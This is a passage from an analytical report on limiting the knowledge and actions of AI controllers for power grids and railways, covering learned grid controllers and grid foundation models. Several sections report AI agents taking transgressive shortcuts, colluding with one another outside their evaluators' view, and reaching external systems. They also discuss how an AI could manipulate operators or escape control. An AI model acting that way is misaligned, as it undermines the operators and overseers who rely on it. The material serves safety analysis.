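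One of the suspected causes may still apply to grid controllers, though. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A grid controller will sometimes face an impossible task too, such as an overload that no permitted action can relieve. A purpose-built controller would then return its least bad plan or an error, because it models only the grid. A general agent could also look for solutions outside the grid, because it knows about much more.

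The premise covers only part of the danger, because the harm people fear most from a grid controller is the blackout itself, which it can cause without outside knowledge. Outside knowledge can affect how far the harm spreads and how long it lasts. Operators can often end a blackout by disconnecting the controller and restoring the network by hand, and a controller with no knowledge of software or people has few ways to obstruct them or to reach a neighboring utility. No one knows how much of the total danger this restriction removes.

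### Inferring what the builders left out

Plenty of evidence shows that a system can excel at one thing without knowing much else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites systems that outperform humans at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images. Bengio and colleagues think such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

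The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less confident in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). "Stunting" is his term for limiting an AI's abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data to a narrow field. The think tank IEET summarises his objections with the example of an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry. The data might contain circumstantial facts that a sufficiently acute mind could work out. It might also bear on other fields in ways that people don't fully understand. And a superintelligent system might deduce a great deal about a subject without any data on it.

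Luuk replies that reasoning alone rarely produces knowledge of the physical world. Archimedes was brilliant, but he couldn't have arrived at relativity, because he lacked the notation, the astronomical records and the experiments that led to it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. However good a hypothesis is, somebody has to test it, and intelligence can't eliminate the time that takes.

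The reply is weakest on attacks against software, which matter most here because they are a standard example of the knowledge withheld from a restricted controller. Luuk concedes that experiments on software run at the speed of a computer. A better answer to Bostrom in this case is that the flaws in a relay's software come from what a programmer happened to write, so a controller could not deduce them from electrical theory. To learn about a flaw, it would have to read a description of it or probe the relay and observe the results.

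So the separation depends partly on what actions the controller can take. If it can send arbitrary messages to other computers on the network, it can in principle experiment on them, and its builders' choice of training data no longer determines what it can learn. A controller that can only open couplers and adjust power plants can learn a lot about the grid but nothing about the relay's code. Household routines are a harder case, because the load data that the controller needs for its job already reflect them. For a general model, experiments would also have to show whether anyone can remove knowledge it has already learned.

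Bostrom's second objection is that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that stunting seems only to delay a superintelligence, since sooner or later somebody less careful will build an unrestricted AI that overtakes the stunted one.

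This problem is much less serious for a utility than for anyone who hopes to make the whole world safe with a limited superintelligence. A line controller doesn't have to outcompete every other AI, and most control rooms would like to buy "another piece of dumb software", as long as it finds good switching plans.

The dilemma also rests on the assumption that an AI has a single level of capability. *Superintelligence 13* asks whether it would be easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount if each of its many capabilities could be at a different level. The line controller is probably the favourable case, since it can be superb at load flows without being able to persuade anyone. Dispatch is less favourable, because it requires knowledge of weather, markets and maintenance. Bengio and colleagues explain that learning systems benefit greatly from a wide variety of tasks and subjects,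 which let them reason by analogy. Restricting a controller's knowledge gives up some of that benefit, and people again have to measure how much.

### What restriction adds to limits on action

If a utility perfectly limited its controller to harmless commands, the controller's knowledge would make no difference. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI without any means of action to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect the world. Even a perfect restriction on knowledge would not guarantee safety, because an AI that controls infrastructure can cause a disaster without the restricted knowledge.

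This asymmetry is a good reason to restrict permissions first. The lessons AISI draws from its incident also support this approach. It plans tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and evaluations that limit in advance how far an agent can stray. None of these measures removes knowledge from a model, but AISI would probably not choose that remedy anyway, because its job is to find out what models can do.

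The case for also restricting knowledge begins with the fact that real limits on action have flaws. Luuk discusses the idea that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that gives access to its most important functions, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. If that were true, control-based safety would be futile. Luuk thinks it doesn't follow from superintelligence, because a quick bypass requires the agent to locate the flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before the defenders respond. Luuk uses this to defend limits on control, but it is also a decent argument for restricting knowledge, because an agent that cannot recognise a software flaw fails at the first step.

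People are another weak point, because an AI that cannot act directly could still manipulate them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers AIs that can only answer questions. They are safer than general AIs, but their users remain vulnerable to social engineering and may become dependent on the answers. According to IEET, Bostrom similarly argued that the humans guarding an AI in a "box" are open to manipulation. TenneT's GridOptions tool has no permission to switch anything, and neither would a general model in its place. But the general model could word its advice persuasively, and an operator with ten minutes to decide might accept it. A ranked list of switching plans, with a line loading beside each one, leaves much less room for persuasion.

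Luuk thinks that good institutions can contain the danger of manipulation. If several people must approve sensitive actions through separate channels, one compromised conversation isn't enough to hand over critical authority. That seems right for slow decisions, such as scheduling a maintenance outage, but it is less reassuring when an operator has to act alone and quickly.

A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail when the first one does. Suppose, using invented figures, that one installation in a hundred has a usable hole in the limits on its controller's actions, that a general model would always exploit it, and that a restricted controller would do so one time in ten. The restriction then lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But one mistake could defeat both safeguards. If a contractor accidentally connects a language model to the internet, the model can take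 new actions and look up whatever its builders removed. The same mistake adds much less to the abilities of a controller that processes only voltages and flows.

The best argument for the fourth premise probably comes from Bengio and colleagues. They describe three pillars of agency: the actions available to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence, which for them includes knowledge. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They still constrain two pillars in their preferred design, an AI that explains the world but doesn't act in it, because they consider redundancy essential in safety.

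An infrastructure controller can't follow that design because it has to act and has to prefer a network that satisfies N-1 to one that doesn't, which is a goal in the relevant sense. Its builders can limit its permissions and define its objective more precisely, but they can't remove either. General knowledge is the only ingredient of dangerous agency that they can remove almost entirely while keeping the controller working.

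### A simulation of both kinds of limit

Luuk also tries to support limits on knowledge and control with numbers from a simulation, in which an agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses one at a time from a large pool. A hundred of them are real, meaning they might bring a gain, and the rest are duds that never do. The agent can test some real hypotheses only after confirming others. Whether a hypothesis brings a gain can also depend on what the agent has already confirmed, and a problem with many such interactions is called rugged.

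Intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share $r$ of the pool would currently bring a gain, the chance that the next pick is productive is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Each test takes the same time for every agent, so for a fixed pool of hypotheses, the more intelligent agent's advantage is the ratio of the two agents' values of $\pi$. Suppose 5 percent of hypotheses are productive. A "superintelligent" agent with $\beta = 0.9$ then succeeds on 90.5 percent of its picks and a "regular" agent with $\beta = 0.1$ on 14.5 percent, an advantage of about 6. The advantage approaches 9, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$, as productive hypotheses become rarer, and disappears if every hypothesis is productive.

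The full experiment has six scenarios and five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs for each combination, or 3,000 in total. "Known at start" in the table is the share of real hypotheses that the agent has already confirmed when timing begins. Checkpoints, which represent approvals and waiting periods, are ten hypotheses that many others depend on. They take 20 times as long to test in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. The last three columns give the average time until an agent has made every gain it can discover.

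| Scenario | Known at start | Duds | Time per test | Checkpoints | Random agent | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 300 | 1 | 0 | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 |
| Digital | 10% | 900 | 1 | 0 | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 |
| Digital with checkpoints | 10% | 900 | 1 | 10 | 927 | 146 | 51.5 |
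| Physical | 10% | 900 | 100 | 0 | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical with checkpoints | 10% | 900 | 100 | 10 | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 |

The table leaves out two levels, a "naive" agent that does somewhat better than the random one in most scenarios and an "oracle" that always picks the best hypothesis but is only slightly faster than the superintelligent agent. The superintelligent agent is 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the regular one across the scenarios, which is within the calculated ceiling. Its advantage is large only in scenarios with many duds to avoid.

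The two digital scenarios differ only in their checkpoints, so comparing them is a fair test of the effect of control. With checkpoints, the superintelligent agent takes 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, though the superintelligent agent still finishes well ahead. A fixed wait adds roughly the same amount of time for both, which is a larger proportional increase for an agent that wastes little time elsewhere.

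However, delays are ill-suited to some controllers, such as one that has to relieve an overload before the disturbance spreads and can't wait for a second person's approval. Restricting a controller's knowledge doesn't slow it down while it is running, which is another point in favour of the fourth premise.

The simulation supports restricting knowledge much more weakly. Luuk compares the first two scenarios with the other four and concludes that low initial knowledge leads to "a longer absolute timeline even for superintelligent agents". The digital scenario without checkpoints contradicts this. In that scenario, the superintelligent agent starts with 10 percent of the knowledge and finishes in 10.5 units of time, compared with 12.2 and 13.1 in the two scenarios where it starts with 70 percent. The oracle also finishes faster with less knowledge, taking 9.4 units compared with 11.4 and 11.7.

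In the scenarios where low knowledge does coincide with a longer timeline for the superintelligent agent, the delay has other explanations. Each test in the physical scenario takes 100 units, so 979 units is about ten tests, the same as in the digital scenario. In the digital scenario with checkpoints, the checkpoints account for the delay.

The random and naive agents take much longer in the digital scenario than in either high-knowledge scenario, but the digital scenario also has three times as many duds as "Disaster waiting to happen" and a more rugged problem. The random agent's average time rises from 300 to 814 while the number of duds rises from 300 to 900, so the extra duds could account for nearly all of the increase.

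An agent with less initial knowledge may finish sooner because of how the end of a run is defined. A run ends when the agent has tested every real hypothesis whose prerequisites it has met, and agents confirm only about 9 to 12 new ones per run in every scenario. An agent that starts with 10 confirmed hypotheses therefore ends with roughly 20, while one that starts with 70 ends with roughly 80. The first agent stops there because it has no reachable hypotheses left to test. If this explanation is right, low initial knowledge limits how far an agent gets more than how fast it goes. That would suit a restricted controller quite well, but the published times don't measure how far an agent gets.

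Luuk also mentions a comparison that has the right design, because it varied only initial knowledge, between 10 and 70 percent. Agents with less initial knowledge took longer, but the agents also ended at different levels of fitness, and the paper gives no figures.

Even a clean result from the simulation would have limited relevance to a power grid, because the simulation has only one kind of knowledge, and all of it helps with the same search. It therefore can't represent a restricted controller, which is supposed to have nearly complete knowledge of one subject and none of another. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the theory, not an empirical model of deployed AI, and that is a fair description of the part about knowledge.

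### Narrow agents that work together

Bengio and colleagues suggest that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They would also limit such an agent's actions to its specialised domain and have a separate AI predict whether a proposed action could cause harm. They propose training the narrow system on data that a general AI without goals of its own generates for one chosen domain. If the domain leaves out subjects such as persuasion and hacking, there could be strong assurances that the narrow system cannot escape human control by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job.

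The qualification "by itself" matters because a narrow agent might create a more capable version of itself or collude with other agents whose skills complement its own. Nobody has to program collusion, because it can be the rational choice for two agents that would both reach their goals more easily at the expense of humans. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider systems without agency the safest, but a controller that acts on the grid has agency.

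AI agents have already cooperated with each other. AISI reports that in the British tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although their evaluators had thought they were isolated from each other. All of these agents were general models that could write to one another in ordinary language.

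A controller that handles only voltages and flows has no language and probably no concept of another agent, so it's hard to see how it could agree to a plan with one. It's more likely that a general agent elsewhere in the utility would use the controller as a tool. The general agent might supply false measurements or alter the controller's objective, and the controller would then carry out a harmful plan with full permission and without detecting that anything was wrong. A utility that runs both systems has to assess them together, because the general agent could supply the outside knowledge that the controller lacks. Restricting the controller's knowledge protects much less if a general model can write to its inputs.

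## Controllers built only for their own physical system

The surest way to keep outside knowledge out of a controller is to train it only on data about its own physical system. Engineers have built many such controllers, mostly in simulators. They usually chose narrow data because the job needed nothing else, and the safety gained by excluding outside knowledge was a side effect. Their results still show how well a controller can work without general knowledge, and where it fails.

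### Learning to relieve an overload

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Nobody can let a controller make its errors on a real network, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, so training takes place in a simulator. At each step $t$, the simulator supplies a state $s_t$, the controller picks an action $a_t$, and the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

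$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the overloaded line, the state might include each line's load as a fraction of its limit, the lines in service, the layout of each substation, and current generation and demand. The actions are opening or closing a coupler, changing a generator's output, and doing nothing. The reward might be one point for each five-minute step in which the city has power, minus a penalty for changing a generator's output.

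The power-flow constraints belong to the simulator. The linear formula for line flows is good enough for calculations by hand, but a realistic simulator solves the full equations for alternating current. At every point $i$ of the network, generation minus demand has to equal the power that flows out into the lines:

$$p_i^{g} - p_i^{d} = v_i \sum_k v_k \left(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}\right)$$

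$$q_i^{g} - q_i^{d} = v_i \sum_k v_k \left(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik} - B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}\right)$$

Here $p$ is active power, which does useful work, and $q$ is reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. The voltage magnitude at point $i$ is $v_i$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the phase difference between points $i$ and $k$. $G$ and $B$ describe the electrical properties of the network, so opening a coupler changes them. Voltages, generator outputs and line flows also have to stay within their limits. The controller doesn't have to solve these equations, because it learns from what happens in the simulator when an action violates a limit.

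As an example of one decision, suppose the three lines carry 240 megawatts, 80 each, and each has a limit of 100. Opening a coupler would send 45 of the 240 megawatts over a longer route that has more than enough capacity. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the three lines fails during the next step. Each megawatt of generation moved subtracts 0.02 points, and a city that still has power after this step is worth another 1,000 points. All these figures are invented, and there is no discounting.

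| Action | Load per line now | Load per line after one failure | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 120, then blackout | 0.999 × 1,001 = 1,000.0 |
| Move 40 MW of generation | 67 | 100 | 1,001 − 0.8 = 1,000.2 |
| Open the coupler | 65 | at most 97.5 | 1,001.0 |

The controller should open the coupler. If that option were unavailable, it should move generation, which is only slightly better than doing nothing. If the chance of failure were 1 in 2,000, doing nothing would be worth 1,000.5 points and would beat paying to move generation, even though it violates N-1. An engineer treats N-1 as binding in both cases, but a learned controller weighs it against cost as one more risk, unless its builders forbid insecure layouts outright or penalise them heavily.

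The controller has to learn these values from experience. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows each action and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the controller has done nothing in this state many times without a failure, so its estimate is 1,001. Then a line fails in the simulator, the city loses power and no further reward follows. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, the estimate drops to about 991, ten times further than it should, and then slowly rises again. Rare failures make the estimate noisy, which is one reason such training can take millions of simulated steps.

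### Learning to Run a Power Network

Most research on learned grid control grew out of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit a controller, and the organisers run it on a simulated network until the scenario ends or the grid collapses. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first edition, in which controllers had to operate a small grid for several days in five-minute steps. The organisers ranked the controllers on ten secret scenarios, and reinforcement learning did best.

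The grid had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The winners combined Q-learning with imitation, in which a controller copies good decisions before it practises on its own. In 2020 the organisers moved to a much more complex network and tested line disconnections and uncertain renewable output separately. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Kelly, 2021) reports that this edition attracted more than 300 participants. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) adds that a team with no knowledge of power networks produced a satisfactory controller, because the simulator supplied the knowledge the team lacked.

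Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used the small 2019 grid again to compare the main methods that had emerged by the 2023 edition. They used 1,004 scenarios, each lasting 28 days (8,064 steps), and set aside a tenth for evaluation. PPO in the table adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. AlphaZero, originally developed for board games, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

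| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-learning | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generation only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, after imitation and staged training | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 7,486 | 92.8% |
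| AlphaZero-style search, simpler reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

Basic Q-learning did worse than leaving the grid alone, so its switching must have caused collapses that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The best controller fell short of the full scenario length by an average of 127 steps, or about ten and a half hours. These percentages measure average survival time, not the share of scenarios survived. If the best controller's failed scenarios ended halfway through on average, the grid would have blacked out in about 3 percent of all scenarios.

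Even that probably overstates the controllers' performance a little. The scores for the top three are averages of each training run's peak, which a utility can't count on getting. Zetto and colleagues also describe the evaluation scenarios as held out of training in one place and as training scenarios in another. If they were training scenarios, the results would be much weaker evidence of how the controllers handle new conditions.

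Two of the design findings concern how much a controller needs to know. A neural network that received only the 20 line loads learned faster than one that received all the data available from the simulator, and it peaked at 7,340 steps compared with 7,287. A version of the search without learned guidance still reached 7,220 steps. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the intelligence in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy. But the search tries out each action on a model of the grid, so the complete controller still has full domain knowledge, including the grid's layout and limits, mostly in a form that engineers wrote and can read.

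The simpler reward in the last row is one point while the grid operates and zero once it fails. With a reward that combined redispatch cost, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal layout, the controller reached only 4,484 steps. The simple reward ignores cost, which is harmless here because the controller can only switch lines and couplers. If the controller could also move generation, this reward would not favor cheaper ways of doing so.

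The competition also leaves out a control room requirement, that the grid be able to withstand the loss of a line. Since 2019, the entries have intervened only when some line comes close to its limit, and Zetto and colleagues set their baseline threshold at 98 percent. The three lines at 80 percent would not trigger such a controller, although losing one would overload the other two, so it would look for a remedy only after the failure. A survival rate of 98 percent therefore doesn't mean that the grid was secure, in the engineering sense, 98 percent of the time. The test grid is also tiny, and rule-based or brute-force entries without reinforcement learning took several top-three places in the competitions.

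### Trains in Flatland

The railway counterpart is Flatland, a simulator that the Swiss Federal Railways created to attract research on rescheduling. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) describes a simplified two-dimensional railway for quick experiments. The simulator generates a random track layout and gives each train a start, a speed and a destination. The task is to get as many trains as possible to their destinations quickly, even when some break down.

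In the usual learning set-up, each train is an agent that makes its own decisions. A train can only follow the track, so it has few possible moves at any point, but its decisions can conflict with those of other trains. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) defines a deadlock as two or more trains blocking one another so that none can move. Two trains that enter a single-track section from opposite ends will be stuck there for the rest of the run. On a real railway, the interlocking would prevent the second train from entering, though a dispatcher could still create a jam elsewhere.

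Machine learning has done less well on railways than on the grid. In the 2020 contest, learned entries were promising but ranked below those from operations research, an older discipline that plans by explicit optimisation, according to *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021). One likely cause, described in *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020), is that some popular methods learn a policy that picks actions at random with certain probabilities. A single mistake can block a line, and a train that picks correctly 99 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of making 50 decisions without one.

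This matters less for restricted controllers than it might seem, because the winning method is even narrower. An optimiser for train schedules contains only the track layout, the timetable and a search procedure, so there is no uncertainty about what else it might have learned in training.

The European project AI4REALNET covers both domains, along with air traffic, and focuses on AI that supports human operators. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, which addresses the same kind of support, the AI assistant recommends actions and learns from operators' feedback, but only the operator carries out actions. The framework is conceptual, so it has no survival rates to compare with those from the competitions.

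### Models trained on many grids

A controller trained on one network is of little use on another, and real networks change whenever a utility builds a line. Grid foundation models are meant to solve this by using one model for many networks. The best known is GridFM, an open-source project with contributions from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and several US national laboratories. *Accelerating Quasi-Static Time Series Simulations with Foundation Models* (2024) describes its aim as "one foundation for all", in contrast to earlier neural solvers that needed separate training for every layout.

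The network is trained much like a language model, but on grid data instead of text. The project's software, described in *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025), hides some of the values in a solved power-flow case and trains the network to fill them in. A penalty for violating the power-balance equations pushes the answers towards physical consistency. The trained network is a fast substitute for a solver, predicting voltages and flows, or the cheapest safe output for each generator. A controller would need something else to turn those predictions into commands.

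GENCO is the project's most developed model, with 20 million adjustable parameters in its largest version. It guesses the state of the grid, calculates how far power in and power out differ at each bus (a connection point in the network), uses these differences to correct its guess, and repeats the process (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, *GENCO*, 2026). After it was trained on a standard network of 118 buses, the average mismatch at each bus was about 0.3 megavolt-amperes, less than 1 percent of the typical power there.

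The model transferred poorly to other networks. Its average mismatch was 49 megavolt-amperes per bus on an unfamiliar 57-bus network, about as much as the power itself, and 870 on a 500-bus network. It still did better than the other learned solvers in the test, but a conventional solver had practically no mismatch on any of the three networks.

Training on more networks helps, at least when the model also trains on some cases from the network where it will be used. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter model on 54 networks with 500 to 4,000 buses. On new conditions in those same networks, its dispatch cost differed from the optimum by 2.45 percent on average. They then used its outputs as starting points for a conventional solver on a 10,000-bus network that was not in the training data. When the model had no further training, the solver solved none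 of 100 cases. After the model had trained on 100 solved cases from the new network, which took under 80 minutes, the solver succeeded in all 100 and typically needed less than a third of the usual iterations.

The best evidence that something carried over from the training on 54 networks comes from an identical model that skipped it. That model received 1,000 solved cases from the new network, ten times as many as the pretrained model, but its answers led to a solution in only 19 of 100 cases. The pretrained model had presumably learned some general relationships between layout, load and flow. On a 6,470-bus network, however, even the retrained model gave no real speed-up over an ordinary start.

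Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, independently tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA. They compared the models with the linear approximation that engineers have long used, since a foundation model that can't beat it has little to offer. Without retraining, GENCO did worse than the linear approximation on every network, including one from its own training set. LUMINA's dispatch error was 17 times that of the linear approximation on an unfamiliar network, even though the network's measured properties all lay within LUMINA's training range. GridSFM did well on networks fairly similar to those it was trained on, but did 10 times worse than the linear approximation on the network least like them.

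Adding a line caused more trouble than removing one. Even a version of GENCO retrained for the 118-bus network had up to 20 times its usual error after an addition, compared with up to 5.5 times after removals. Jolotia and Pareek give a neat explanation. Let the matrix $B_0$ describe how strongly the points of the intact grid are connected. A new line between two points changes it to

$$B_+ = B_0 + b\,aa^{\top}, \qquad b > 0$$

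where $b$ is the strength of the new connection and $a$ marks its two ends. Removing a line subtracts a term of the same kind. Training data made of an intact grid and versions with missing lines therefore contain only matrices at or below $B_0$, and no average of them can reach $B_+$. The model has to extrapolate. This argument uses the linear approximation, so it is only a guide to the full problem.

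For an operator, the difficulty of detecting these failures is a bigger problem than their size. LUMINA doesn't take a line's electrical properties as an input, so when the testers lengthened several lines, its answer stayed the same even though the correct answer changed. Its internal mismatch, the only warning sign that doesn't require a solver, also stayed the same. With GridSFM, adding one line pushed the nearest generators' reactive power outside their limits by an average of 482 percent of their range. The error in total cost remained at 1.1 percent, so a utility that monitored only cost would have missed the problem.

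### The 4,000-fold speed claim

Duane Rudolph Verner manages the department for global energy security at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. At a conference in Washington on 18 November 2026, he said that a new AI model could do calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities currently can (MeriTalk, 2026). He said that Argonne and other national laboratories had developed the model, and that the figure came from demonstration projects. The figure can't be checked because the MeriTalk report doesn't specify the model, the calculation, the hardware, the network or any measure of accuracy.

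Verner may have meant a model from the GridFM family. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* lists Argonne among the main contributors to the grid foundation model that Brookhaven National Laboratory uses, and quotes Brookhaven's Hendrik Hamann on speed-ups of up to 1,000-fold. The match is only plausible, since that figure is well below 4,000-fold.

Documented figures are much lower. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning* claims a speed-up of about 12 times for scheduling power plants, which is a different task and comes from an older line of work. Puech and colleagues report up to 30 times for power flow and up to 81 times for finding the cheapest safe dispatch. They also warn that many published comparisons run the neural network on parallel graphics chips and the solver on a single processor core. A model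 that is 40 times faster than a well-run solver would be 4,000 times faster than a utility's solver running on a hundredth of the computing power. Verner's phrase "most utilities" allows for such a difference in computing power.

Either way, the number measures how fast a model calculates, which has little bearing on whether it could control anything. The planned uses are also analytical. The US Department of Energy has awarded $14.2 million for a three-year GridFM project, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. The project aims to run a billion simulations of new demand in a day, or about 11,600 a second. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) mentions another use, finding vulnerabilities in the grid. A model that can quickly run through every combination of failures is good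 at finding the worst ones, whether the person using it wants to protect the grid or attack it.

### A language model for one technical subject

The models described so far process numbers. Operators may also want a system that can read a work order or explain a plan in words, and language models usually learn to do that from a large part of the internet. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) instead propose a language model trained on a single technical domain. They take the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism that describes attention concentrated on a few interests.

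By definition, the builders of a monotropic model deliberately restrict its data, accepting poor performance elsewhere in return for depth. The data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models. The finished system should behave predictably within its domain and be openly incompetent outside it. The definition also includes a weaker form, in which a model trains first on general text and then only on domain data. Such a model could retain much of its outside knowledge, so a system labelled monotropic isn't necessarily restricted.

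Their demonstration model, Mini-Enedina, is of the strict kind. It has 37.5 million parameters, very few for a language model, and calculates the bending, stress and fatigue of rotating machine shafts. (These "power transmission" shafts transmit mechanical power and have nothing to do with the electrical grid.) The training data consist of 60,000 synthetic problems in Portuguese, each with a worked solution, the Python code that produces it and a set of checks, totaling 621 million tokens, or word fragments.

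The builders tested the model on 6,000 further problems from the same generator. Every answer had the right structure and passed an automatic check of its numbers. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 1.08 to 1.09, where 1 is certainty. This means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 93 percent. Much of each answer is boilerplate code and formatting, as Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge, so the model was probably less certain about the numbers. On the hardest problems, 15 percent of answers did not stop where they should have.

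They also asked the model about history, literature and general physics, and it produced repetitive, incoherent text. This is encouraging for a restricted system, but they don't report how many questions they asked or how many the model failed. The result also falls short of their own definition, which calls for explicit incompetence and ideally a refusal. A person would spot the gibberish at once, but software that passes the model's output to equipment might not unless it had a check for it.

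The broader claims are arguments, not experimental results. One is a conjecture that, for a fixed computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by its breadth cannot exceed some limit. There is no proof, and the experiment doesn't test it because it includes no general model trained further on the same problems. Another claim is that a monotropic model minimises expected harm. This follows if the model makes almost no errors inside its domain and refuses everything outside it, but those two conditions are most of what one would want to establish. No engineer reviewed the model's answers. The demonstration does show that a language model can become fluent in one narrow technical task without training on any general text, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to describe a restricted controller's training data completely.

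### What they lack and what they can still learn

The best controller on the small test grid picks from a fixed list of switching actions. It has no text input through which an intruder could give it instructions and no output that could reach another computer. Its neural network can use what it has learned only to choose among those actions. Flatland's trains are restricted in the same way. This is about as strong as a restriction on knowledge such as software exploits can be, and it depends as much on the narrow inputs and outputs as on the training data.

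Controllers built only to run a power grid still learn directly how to cause a blackout. A controller trained to keep the grid running has to collapse it many times in simulation, and it learns from each collapse which layouts to avoid. Someone with the simulator could use the same software to train an attacking controller by rewarding grid failure instead. The original controller may also help an attacker, since its estimates rank dangerous actions lowest.

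Withholding a measurement from a foundation model is a weak way to keep that measurement secret, because the model is trained to fill in hidden values. If a utility removes a military base's load from the data but the model still receives the flows on the surrounding lines, reconstructing the load is very close to its training task. The same ability is useful to operators, since GENCO can also estimate the state of a grid from incomplete and noisy measurements.

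A model for many networks also departs from the idea of a controller that knows only its own system. Utilities supply real operational data to the GridFM project. It is an open question whether a finished model could reveal anything about a particular contributor's grid. Even if it could not, a utility that starts from a shared model can no longer say that its controller has learned only from its own network. Synthetic networks avoid the problem but are less realistic.

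Purpose-built agents may learn to communicate with one another. The 2020 work on Flatland that criticised randomised policies also suggested that trains could use reinforcement learning to develop a protocol for negotiating who goes first at a bottleneck. That would be a sensible way to resolve deadlocks, but it also means that agents without human language can coordinate if their builders give them a channel and a shared reward. The absence of text is therefore only a partial defence against collusion, and a utility with several learned controllers should decide deliberately what they can send to one another.

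Human feedback is the easiest of these routes to overlook. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the assistant learns from operators' reactions to its recommendations. If the reward depends on acceptance, the assistant can learn which plans operators approve, and perhaps that they approve more readily late in a shift or when there are few alternatives. It would then know something about persuasion, even without training on any text. Builders can reduce this risk by scoring each recommendation on the simulated state of the grid and using the operators' reactions only to find errors.

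## Removing or withholding knowledge from a general model

Control room dispatchers read maintenance requests, write switching instructions and talk to neighbouring operators. A controller trained only on voltages and flows can do none of this. Mini-Enedina learned one technical task without any general text, but all its examples came from a single problem generator, and work orders from hundreds of engineers are much messier. A utility that wants a system for this kind of language work would probably start from a general model, or from the recipe for training one, and try to leave out knowledge the job doesn't require.

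Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any field today are general ones, and that most specialised models are general models with some extra training. They also ran an experiment that suggests one reason narrow training can fail.

In one experiment, a small neural network receives 64 bits and has to determine whether the number of ones in a chosen group is odd or even. Four small tasks each use a different group of four bits, and one large task, the hardest, uses all 16 of those bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the large one within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the large task alone. A network that can solve the small tasks only has to combine their answers to solve the large one, but a network trained only on the large task has no simpler skill to build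 on.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The small tasks in the experiment were also parts of the large one. For a line controller, the equivalent would be easier grid problems, and one of the switching controllers on the 2019 test grid did improve after imitation and staged training that used only grid data. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on varied problems within a domain. It is weak evidence for teaching a grid controller history and medicine, and the need to handle language is a better reason to start from a general model.

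### Filtering the training data

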